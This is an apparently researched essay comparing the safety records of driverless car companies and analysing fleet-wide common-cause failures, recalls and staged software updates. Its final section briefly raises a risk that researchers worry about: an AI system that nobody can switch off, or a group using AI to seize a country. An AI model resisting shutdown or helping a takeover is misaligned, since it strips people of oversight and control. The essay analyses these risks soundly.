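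Companies also have good reasons to keep near misses to themselves. A recording could help an injured person's lawyer or a competitor, and it may show bystanders who never agreed to be recorded. In July, Tesla said its driverless taxis had gone 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*), but Tesla itself decided which incidents were notable. Regulators require reports of many crashes, but a near miss is harder to define, and punishing companies for the near misses they report would encourage them to stop looking. An integrated firm that hides a near miss can still fix its own machines, while a robot maker that hides one from the supplier of its AI model may leave the same fault in every other robot that runs the model.

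## What does the record of driverless cars show?

Driverless cars are the closest thing to a natural experiment on how ownership affects safety, because companies with different structures have run them on public streets for years. The evidence is weak because few companies have taken part, and they differ in their sensors, roads, use of human supervisors and crash reporting. It is also more useful for studying the effects of who controls the driving software and who builds the car than the effects of frontier labs' involvement. As far as is publicly known, no lab's general-purpose model has directly driven paying passengers.

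Waymo writes the driving software and runs the taxis but buys its cars. Tesla writes the software, runs the taxis and also builds the cars. Cruise and its owner, the carmaker General Motors (GM), together did the same until GM closed the taxi business. Aurora supplies driving software for trucks that other companies build.

### Waymo's own comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares the crashes from its 271.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same places, excluding freeways. Its cars drove those miles up to the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human figures come from police reports. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, and it raises the human injury figure because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

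| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the car being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

The injury categories are based on the worst injury to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's charts show confidence intervals without giving their values, but we can estimate them from the crash counts. Waymo says it had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%, so humans would have had about 58 and Waymo had about 3. A count of 3 is compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. Crashes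 with any injury are more common. Waymo had about 182, compared with an expected 1,023 for human drivers, so the range is narrower, from 79% to 85%.

Waymo updates those figures on its website. The latest journal article it lists, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025), uses the same methods and covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer serious crashes, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The website's figures now cover nearly five times as many miles, which has removed most of that uncertainty.

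### An outside check, worked through

快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026) objected that Waymo's employees had produced its research and that nobody could verify it independently. The second objection is overstated, since Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counts. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, has also done its own study.

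*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS, reviews 736 crash reports from 2021 to 2024 that companies were required to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The requirement covered even trivial contact, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the reports.

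By that standard, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles in the same areas and years. The rates are

Waymo: 64 / 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

Humans: 900,509 / 222,000 ≈ 4.06 crashes per million miles

Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 0.315, so Waymo's cars crashed about 68% less often. Nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, because the human count is so large. When a rate rests on n crashes, the standard error of its logarithm is about 1/√n, which here is 1/8. The 95% confidence interval is therefore

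0.315 × e^(±1.96/8) ≈ 0.25 to 0.40

This matches the interval that Teoh and colleagues published. Waymo's true crash rate in those years was probably 60% to 75% below the human rate.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 crashes, and the same calculation gives a plausible range of 4% to 56% lower. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but it had only two crashes there, so its true rate could have been anywhere from 87% lower to nearly four times as high.

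### Choosing the human benchmark

The choice of human benchmark can affect a safety comparison more than chance does. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS estimates 1.27. Waymo's adjustment for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in this roughly fivefold difference. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo focuses on the dense parts of the city where its taxis operate, while IIHS used the whole urban area.

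Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. IIHS found about 76% fewer, using its own method and an earlier period. Waymo's adjustment for location is reasonable, since a taxi working downtown all day meets more pedestrians than a suburban commuter does. But someone comparing two companies could produce a large difference just by using a different benchmark for each.

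Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a taxi driving to its next customer has nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count, 31 were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the effect using crashes from several driverless operators. People were hurt in 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers and 28% of driverless crashes, but the driverless share was 44% when someone was in the car. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbag figures don't depend on whether anyone is in its cars, and they show a similar reduction.

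Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but this seems to explain very little of the difference in injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo worked on the study with the insurer Swiss Re, so the study is not fully independent.

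The comparison for deaths is still unsettled. "No one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet," the safety researcher Philip Koopman said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. He thinks Waymo needs a billion miles. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that this would take about 20 years without a single death at the rate of deployment at the time.

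The existing figures allow a rough comparison of fatal crash rates. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have had about six over Waymo's 271 million. Waymo had about three serious or fatal crashes, excluding any whose police reports it could not obtain. If all three were fatal, luck could easily explain the difference, because a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. If only one was fatal, the chance of a result that low would be under 2%. The figures therefore provide some evidence on deaths, but not much.

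In early 2026, The Argument replied to *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026). *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* said that Waymos had an 80% to 90% lower risk of a serious crash than human drivers. The Argument has the better case on injuries for Waymo on city streets. Zipper's doubt holds for deaths, and certainly for other companies.

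### Tesla's driverless taxis

Tesla began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The cars had 14 reported crashes in those eight months. Fortune (2026) estimated that they had driven 800,000 miles, or 57,000 miles per crash. Tesla's benchmark for an average driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the taxis crashed about four times as often. Fortune also used a national figure of one crash every 500,000 miles and found that the taxis' crash rate was eight times as high.

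The factor of eight is too high because it relies on a national total of crashes, which counts a crash between two cars once even though both drivers have had a crash. According to national figures that Waymo quotes for 2022, American vehicles were involved in 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have had 2.6 crashes in 800,000 miles, so Tesla's 14 is about five times as many.

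Tesla also had to report bumps that few people would mention to the police. If 22% of its crashes were worth reporting to the police, the share IIHS found among earlier reports, Tesla had about three such crashes, close to the number for human drivers. The share was probably higher, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, just before Tesla's service began. Tesla's taxis may have been about as safe as human drivers or several times worse, even with monitors on board to prevent some crashes.

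Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 43 taxi crashes in the federal reports since July 2025, 19 with monitors and 24 without. The driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles through September, so they had about 12 reported crashes per million miles (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 18). This rate can't be compared with the 1.28 that IIHS calculated for Waymo, because nobody has sorted Tesla's crashes by whether a reasonable person would report them.

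Tesla's driverless cars seem to have crashed less often per mile as the service grew, though the numbers are small and the mileage figures are Tesla's. Their crashes rose from three a month in early summer to nine in August and six in September. Motorhead concluded that crashes were growing faster than mileage. But by late July the driverless cars had covered 380,000 miles, according to 快科技, and crashed about nine times, or once every 42,000 miles. The next 15 crashes came over about 1.6 million miles, or once every 107,000.

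Injuries would be a better measure, but there are too few to use. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash in August or September that hospitalized someone. If that was the only injury crash in 2 million miles, the true rate could be anything up to 2.8 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is well within that range.

One month of crash reports can be used to support very different claims about safety. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) found two incidents in filings from mid-June to mid-July, and in both a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla. Being hit while stationary is typical of driverless cars. Jang found that, in rear-end crashes serious enough to be counted, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit other vehicles.

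Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator had taken control, three of them after Tesla began removing the monitors. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox described no such crash. Tesla listed its automated system as engaged in all five, so somebody counting crashes without reading the descriptions would blame the software for a human's mistake. In four of the five, though, the remote operator was needed because the car had stopped or could not continue by itself.

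### Tesla's supervised driving

Tesla's figures for customers' cars need to be considered separately from those for driverless cars. Customers' cars use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system, so their crash rate reflects the driver and the software together. It can make the software look safer than it is when drivers take over in time, or more dangerous when they stop paying attention.

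Tesla's leaders have said that a car using the system is ten times safer than one driven by a person, and Musk has presented a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA in June 2026 to object to the method behind these figures, drawing partly on a Reuters investigation. They also complained that Tesla redacts its crash reports (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

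The most serious objection is that Tesla counted its own cars' crashes when an airbag deployed, but counted human drivers' crashes when a vehicle needed towing. Many cars need a tow after a crash too mild to set off an airbag, so the human rate looked worse. According to the senators, federal data on airbag crashes were available.

Tesla also counts a crash against its software only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting window is 30 seconds. If a car drifts towards a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before hitting it, the crash falls within NHTSA's window, but Tesla counts it as human driving in its safety statistics. Eight seconds is a long time to recover, so such crashes may be rare, but nobody outside Tesla can tell.

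Two other problems probably make the system look safer than it is. Tesla compares its cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older and has fewer safety features. Tesla also learns about crashes through the car's data connection, and a severe enough crash can destroy the equipment that sends the report.

The federal reports point to a growing number of serious crashes, though growth in use explains at least part of the increase. Motorhead counted 950 crashes with airbags deployed in Teslas using driver assistance from January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. City driving rose from 36% to 42% of the miles in Tesla's reports. Cities are harder to drive in than highways, so the average crash rate could rise even if the software improved on both. These numbers can't show whether the system is safer than an attentive person driving the same new car.

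### Dangerous driving without a crash

Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition claiming that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA listed no crashes or injuries.

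NHTSA has opened the review only to decide whether to grant the petition. Three videos are too few to show how often the cars speed. But if the claim is right, it would be terrible to wait for injury statistics to confirm it, because a child hit at 35 miles an hour is much more likely to die than one hit at 20.

Waymo has a similar problem, which shows that a company can have an excellent injury record and still repeatedly break an important rule. In November, NHTSA began examining whether a software recall had stopped Waymo's taxis from passing stopped school buses. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

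### Cruise

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her too. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a minor crash. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour before stopping. She survived with severe injuries, and Teoh and colleagues think the dragging probably made them worse.

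Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the staff had tried to show regulators the full video and relied on it to reveal the dragging, which they did not mention. A bad internet connection may have prevented some officials from seeing it. Cruise showed journalists a clip that ended before the car dragged the woman. Its early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

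California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and the company halted driverless service across the country two days later. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA. In a separate criminal case, it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and moved the technical work to driver assistance. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding.

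Cruise's ordinary crash record was also poor. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported, but they lacked the mileage data to calculate a rate. Cruise said in 2023 that it had passed 5 million driverless miles. If that is about right, it had about 8 crashes per million miles (confidence interval roughly 6 to 11). Waymo's rate in San Francisco, where most of Cruise's crashes took place, was 1.56, and the rate for human drivers was 2.4.

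That estimate is rough, partly because Cruise did much of its driving at night, when crashes are more common. But Chen and Shladover (2024) found a similar pattern when they compared crashes per mile within San Francisco, excluding freeways. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than Uber's human drivers, and Cruise's crashed more often.

Testing can easily miss an event as rare as the dragging. Cruise estimated afterwards that a similar collision would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of encountering one over 5 million miles was between 5% and 39%.

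### A supplier to several makers

Aurora develops driving software for trucks and works with Volvo and PACCAR (the maker of Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks), but neither manufacturer controls it. In May 2025 Aurora began hauling freight in Texas with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks PACCAR asked it to put a person back in the seat because the truck contained prototype parts. Aurora said this wasn't necessary for safety but agreed.

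So a separate manufacturer used its influence to make a supplier more cautious after the supplier had decided its system was ready. Nobody knows whether the request prevented an accident.

Aurora's safety record is too short to compare with Waymo's. By October 2025, its trucks had driven 100,000 miles without a driver at the controls and without a crash that Aurora attributed to its software. By the formula used earlier for testing, that record shows only that such crashes happen fewer than about 30 times per million miles. Highway freight is also very different from city taxi service. In addition, Aurora counts only crashes it considers its software's fault, while Waymo counts all crashes.

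### How much ownership explains

The table brings together what is known about the four companies. The results come from different measures, so they cannot be ranked.

| Company | Maker of the vehicle | Main sensors | Driverless miles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Jaguar and others | Cameras, radar, lidar | 271 million by June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark |
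| Tesla | Tesla | Cameras | Nearly 2 million by September 2026 | About 12 crashes of any reported kind per million miles |
| Cruise | GM, its owner | Cameras, radar, lidar | About 5 million by late 2023 | About 8 police-reportable crashes per million miles |
| Aurora | Volvo, PACCAR | Cameras, radar, lidar | 100,000 by October 2025 | Too few miles to tell |

Cruise and Waymo are the most useful companies to compare, because they drove in the same city in the same period, with similar sensors and no one at the wheel, and each had a rich parent company. Yet Cruise seems to have crashed about five times as often. Experience and caution are more likely causes than sensors and roads, which were too similar to explain much of the gap. Waymo grew out of a project that began in 2009 and expanded slowly, while Cruise put hundreds of cars into San Francisco within two years of its first public driverless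 rides.

Ownership may have influenced that caution. GM had told investors that Cruise could earn $1 billion in revenue in 2025, which gave Cruise a reason to hurry. Alphabet let Waymo operate for many years with very little revenue. If this difference mattered, the owner's patience mattered more than ownership itself, and the carmaker that controlled the whole vehicle was less patient than the software company that bought its cars.

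Tesla and Waymo differ in too many ways to support even this limited conclusion. Tesla relies on cameras, has driven less than a hundredth as many driverless miles as Waymo, and operates in different places. Location alone can change crash rates a lot. In the IIHS data, human drivers in Phoenix crashed almost twice as often per mile as those in San Francisco. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that inconsistent reporting leaves no common standard for judging the companies' safety claims. With only four companies and at least five important differences between them, a statistician could explain the results with almost any one of those differences.

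Driverless cars appear to share some behaviour regardless of who owns them. When Jang removed the dominant operator from the data, the other companies' cars still rear-ended another vehicle only about once for every seven times they were rear-ended. The confidence interval was wide, but even its upper end was less than half the ratio for human drivers. Software that keeps a safe distance and doesn't get distracted would produce this pattern under any corporate structure.

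Better data could at least separate the car's effect on crash rates from the software's. Waymo could publish crash rates for each model it buys, and Aurora could do the same for Volvo and PACCAR trucks once they have driven enough miles. Measuring the effect of ownership would require a rarer arrangement, such as one company's software running in similar cars on the same streets, with a separate maker controlling some of the fleet. Outsiders would also need mileage, which NHTSA does not require companies to report, although it does require them to report crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles in enough detail to calculate a rate.

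## How bad can one fault be when one model runs many machines?

Driverless cars mostly crash one at a time, so crash rates reveal little about a fault that thousands of machines share. The harm from such a fault depends on how badly one machine can hurt people and how many machines fail together. So far, fleet-wide failures of driverless cars have mostly blocked streets. But even a fleet with a low average risk can hurt many people in a single day, and this may be impossible to predict from its past record.

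### How much harm one machine can do

A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 2,000 kg car at 30 metres a second (67 miles an hour) carries 900 kJ. A 70 kg humanoid that topples from standing releases about 0.6 kJ, because its centre of mass drops by about 0.9 metres. The car has about 1,500 times as much energy as the falling humanoid, and a loaded 36-tonne truck at the same speed has 18 times as much as the car.

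A robot can crush someone with very little energy, so energy is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A robot that traps a hand against a table and presses with 200 newtons over one centimetre uses only 2 joules. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that share a workspace with people, limits sustained force on the hand or chest to 140 newtons, based on the force at which people begin to feel pain. Holding up a 20 kg box takes 196 newtons, so a robot strong enough for warehouse work can exceed that limit.

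If a robot 1.7 metres tall falls over without bending, its head hits the ground at about 7 metres a second and could kill a toddler in its path. If it drops a 15 kg box from 1.5 metres, the box lands with 220 joules of energy. A robot that uses tools can cause harm with little energy of its own, by spilling hot oil on someone or by leaving the gas on and burning down a block of flats. Still, most humanoid accidents would probably hurt one or two people, while a car at speed can kill a whole family.

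### Rockets and satellites

SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket carries about 500 tonnes of propellant, which holds several million times the energy of the speeding car. As far as is publicly known, no general-purpose AI model steers the rocket. Onboard software lands its first stage by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem to find a path to the pad. SpaceX's Starlink satellites also use specialised software to avoid collisions. SpaceX told the US communications regulator that the satellites made about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025.

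In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, to plan two drives of the Perseverance rover on Mars, of 210 and 246 metres. The laboratory is a customer that Anthropic doesn't control, and its own engineers tested the commands on a simulated rover before sending them.

Rockets also have a safeguard that cars and robots lack, a flight termination system that destroys a rocket if it strays towards people. On Falcon 9, separate computers with their own navigation sensors compare the rocket's position with limits that engineers set before launch. These computers don't rely on the guidance software, so they should still work if that software fails. American rules require the onboard part of such a system to be 99.9% reliable, with 95% confidence. By the testing formula used earlier, showing this by trials alone would take about 3,000 successes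 in a row, so engineers also rely on analysis and on tests of each component.

An independent safeguard can still have faults of its own. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the termination system set off its explosives as intended, but the rocket tumbled for about another 40 seconds before it broke up.

Satellites carry no such explosives, because the fragments could hit other satellites. SpaceX instead flies Starlink satellites low enough that a dead one falls out of orbit within about five years. A single solar storm in February 2022 destroyed up to 40 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites. In July 2025, a single software failure in the company's network cut off Starlink users around the world for about two and a half hours.

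### The arithmetic of failing together

A backup unit gives no protection against a mistake in software that it shares with the main unit. The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, is a well-known example of this kind of common-cause failure. The rocket had two identical units for measuring its motion, in case one broke. Both ran the same software, and both failed when a number grew too large for the space that programmers had given it. The backup failed a fraction of a second before the main unit. The rocket veered off course and was lost about 40 seconds into the flight.

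Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful fault on any day. If the faults are independent, the fleet averages one a day, and the chance of exactly k faults is very nearly

P(k) = e^(−1) / k!

If 10,000 robots each have an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of a fault each day, the chance of more than ten faults in a day is about 1 in 100 million. The company could expect one such day in roughly 270,000 years. If all the faults instead come from one shared trigger with the same 1-in-10,000 daily chance, the average is still one fault a day, but all 10,000 robots fail together about once in 27 years.

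| | Independent faults | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average faults per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without a fault | 37% | 99.99% |
| Chance of more than ten in a day | About 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Faults on the worst day | Rarely more than ten | 10,000 |

Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. Nuclear engineers often use a "beta factor", the share of each machine's risk that comes from causes affecting all the machines at once. If that share is 1%, the chance of all 10,000 robots failing on a given day is one in a million. The fleet would still average one fault a day, and the robots would nearly always fail separately, so the company's safety record would look the same as if the shared cause didn't exist. Nobody has published a beta factor for a robot fleet, and estimating one would be very hard before the first fleet-wide failure.

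A shared flaw also needs a trigger, which often only some of the machines encounter. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). If these mistakes were independent and averaged one a day, which is probably too high, seven or more in a day would happen about once in 33 years, so they almost certainly had a common cause. The seven taxis were only 0.2% of the 3,871 vehicles Waymo recalled, because most of the fleet was somewhere else.

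A sudden fault in an update or a central server could affect every machine running at the time. Tesla's customers drive about 34 million miles a day with its supervised software. If those cars average 25 miles an hour, about 57,000 of them are using it at any moment. If a fault made them all swerve and one driver in 100 (an invented figure) failed to correct it, about 570 cars would crash at almost the same time. A driverless taxi has no driver to correct the swerve.

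### When a whole fleet stops

Stopping to ask for help is usually safe when one self-driving car does it, but on the evening of December 20, 2025, hundreds of Waymo's taxis needed help. A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), while a backlog of requests built up.

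Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed account. The lights began failing around noon, and the cars coped until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above normal. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some stops had other causes, including ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, probably mistook stops for cars when it reported that more than 1,500 taxis had stalled.

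A queue for remote help can grow suddenly. Suppose remote workers can answer ten requests a minute. The wait stays short if nine arrive each minute, but if twelve arrive, 120 cars are waiting after an hour, and the last one will wait 12 minutes. These figures are invented because Waymo declined to tell city officials how many remote workers it has for each car.

At least three taxis got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that emergency workers once waited 53 minutes for an answer. A commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, pointed out that some taxis were blocking other taxis. Workers may have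 needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the system handles each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for a surge in these requests, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask for help less often. Those changes address dark traffic lights, but the next trigger may be different. Over the July 4 holiday in 2026, Waymo's taxis ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). Hundreds of stopped taxis could do more harm in an earthquake or a large fire, as Axios warned in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

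On March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's taxis in Wuhan stopped, many in the middle of the road, because of what police called a "system failure", Firstpost reported. The passengers got out safely.

### What recalls reveal

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how an update can put a fault into an entire fleet, in this case all 3,067 driverless vehicles. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses. In August 2025 it released software that predicted other road users' behavior in a new way, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). After that change, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

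When machines share software, one incident is evidence about all of them. After learning of one school-bus violation, NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that there had probably been other violations. Claims Journal reported that schools in Austin eventually recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

Waymo corrected the software in every car by November 17, eight weeks after the first known event, but its taxis kept passing school buses. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a case in Austin on January 12, 2026, that had a different cause. The car stopped correctly and prompted a remote worker to say whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human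 drivers also passed the bus.

Tesla's recall of December 2023 was far larger, but the cars did not all fail at once. It covered 2,031,220 cars with Autosteer, a driver-assistance feature, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). NHTSA had concluded that Tesla's warnings and controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed but issued the recall. All the cars had this weakness, but each crash also required an inattentive driver and something to hit, so the crashes happened separately over several years. NHTSA later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which misuse of the system apparently played a part.

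Tesla sent the fix over the air, but some cars still didn't have it more than a year later. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that 90% of the cars had the fix in the first quarterly count, in spring 2024. By July 2025 the share was 98.6%, which left 28,633 cars without the fix.

| Fault | Vehicles | First known sign | Software fix installed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
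| Waymo: school buses | 3,067 | September 2025 | All by November 17, 2025 | More violations |
| Waymo: flooded roads | 3,791 | April 2026 | Still in development in May 2026 | Waymo restricted driving the same day |
| Waymo: freeway construction | 3,871 | April 2026 | All by June 29, 2026 | Similar errors from October |
| Tesla: inattentive drivers | 2,031,220 | Investigation in August 2021 | 98.6% by July 2025 | NHTSA began reviewing the fix in April 2024 |

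A company can send out a repair quickly and still not fix the fault. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight more times between October 1 and November 6, 2026 (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026). Waymo updated the software on November 6, but three cars entered closed lanes within days. California then barred Waymo's taxis from freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. It was still working on a remedy when it announced another recall (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recall covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes.

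### One fleet or many brands

An integrated firm can put a fault into its whole fleet with one update and remove it with another. Waymo's response to flooding shows the advantage of central control. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo taxi slowed for floodwater on a 40-mile-an-hour road but drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its entire fleet of 3,791 cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

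Waymo could do this because it owns and operates the cars. It did not need to share a parent company with Google DeepMind. Tesla also wrote its own software, but it had sold its cars, and the last few per cent of owners took more than a year to get the fix. Controlling the machines in use probably matters more for repairs than owning the lab.

A lab that licenses one model to twelve makers, each with 10,000 robots, could have all 120,000 fail on the same day. The lab would have to correct the model, and each maker might then have to test and install the correction, so the slowest maker's customers would stay exposed the longest. Nobody has yet seen this happen with robots, but the airbag supplier Takata shows how far one supplier's fault can spread. Its inflators could explode and throw metal fragments at people in the car. American recalls covered about 67 million inflators, in vehicles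 from 19 manufacturers, and took many years. A model's supplier should be able to fix a fault much faster, because software needs no replacement parts.

Software suppliers can also fail faster. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not receive the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. A robot that no longer starts would have the same problem.

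Licensing has its own protection if makers install new versions on different dates, because the first maker to have trouble can warn the rest. That protection disappears when the model runs on the lab's servers and the lab changes it for everyone at once.

The same connections create a security risk. Someone who took over an integrated firm's update system could reach its whole fleet, and a break-in at a lab could affect every maker that uses its model. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep remotely. Companies can reduce the risk by having machines reject updates that lack a valid digital signature and by requiring several people to approve each release.

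### Limiting the worst day

Releasing an update in stages limits the harm from a fault that appears immediately. If the first stage is 1% of 10,000 robots, 100 robots fail instead of all of them. CrowdStrike had not staged the kind of update that caused its failure, and afterwards it promised to start doing so.

A gradual release can miss a fault with a rarer trigger. Waymo began releasing its faulty school-bus software on August 20, 2025, and had it on most of the fleet by mid-September, but the first known violation was on September 22. No reasonable trial period would have included a power cut across a third of San Francisco.

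Staging a repair also leaves the fault on some machines for longer. Waymo took 12 days to install its school-bus fix across the fleet. A company can address this by immediately restricting what the machines do, as Waymo did with floods, and then staging the new software.

Another approach is to run different models on different machines. If half the robots use one model and half use another, and the two have no faults in common, the number of failures on the worst day falls from 10,000 to 5,000. The company then has to test both models, and each accumulates operating experience half as fast. An integrated firm therefore has little reason to do this. In an industry with several competing labs, different machines run different models without anyone planning it.

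Different versions often share faults, though. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 people independently wrote a program to the same specification. In a million tests, two or more of the programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than independent faults would explain. Language models also share errors. In 2025 Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Waymo's flooding fault affected both its fifth-generation and sixth-generation systems.

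A simple safety function that is separate from the model gives better protection. Suppose a faulty update makes 10,000 robots swing their arms too hard, and each robot has a force limiter with its own sensors and circuit. If the limiters fail independently one time in 1,000, about ten robots hit with full force and the rest stop. Thousands of stopped robots can also cause trouble, as stopped robotaxis did in San Francisco, but usually much less. But if the same update also changes the limiter's settings, one mistake could disable the limiters on all 10,000 robots. A company therefore has good reason never to update the model and the limiter together.

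## Does owning machines raise the risk of catastrophe?

When a bad update stops a fleet of taxis, people notice quickly and start fixing the problem. Some researchers worry about much worse outcomes, such as an AI system that nobody can switch off, or a small group that uses AI to take over a country. A firm that owned both the robots and the model could make these outcomes more likely once robots can do most physical work. In 2026 robots are too few and too clumsy for that, so integration adds little to the risk of catastrophe, but it could add much more if robots keep improving.

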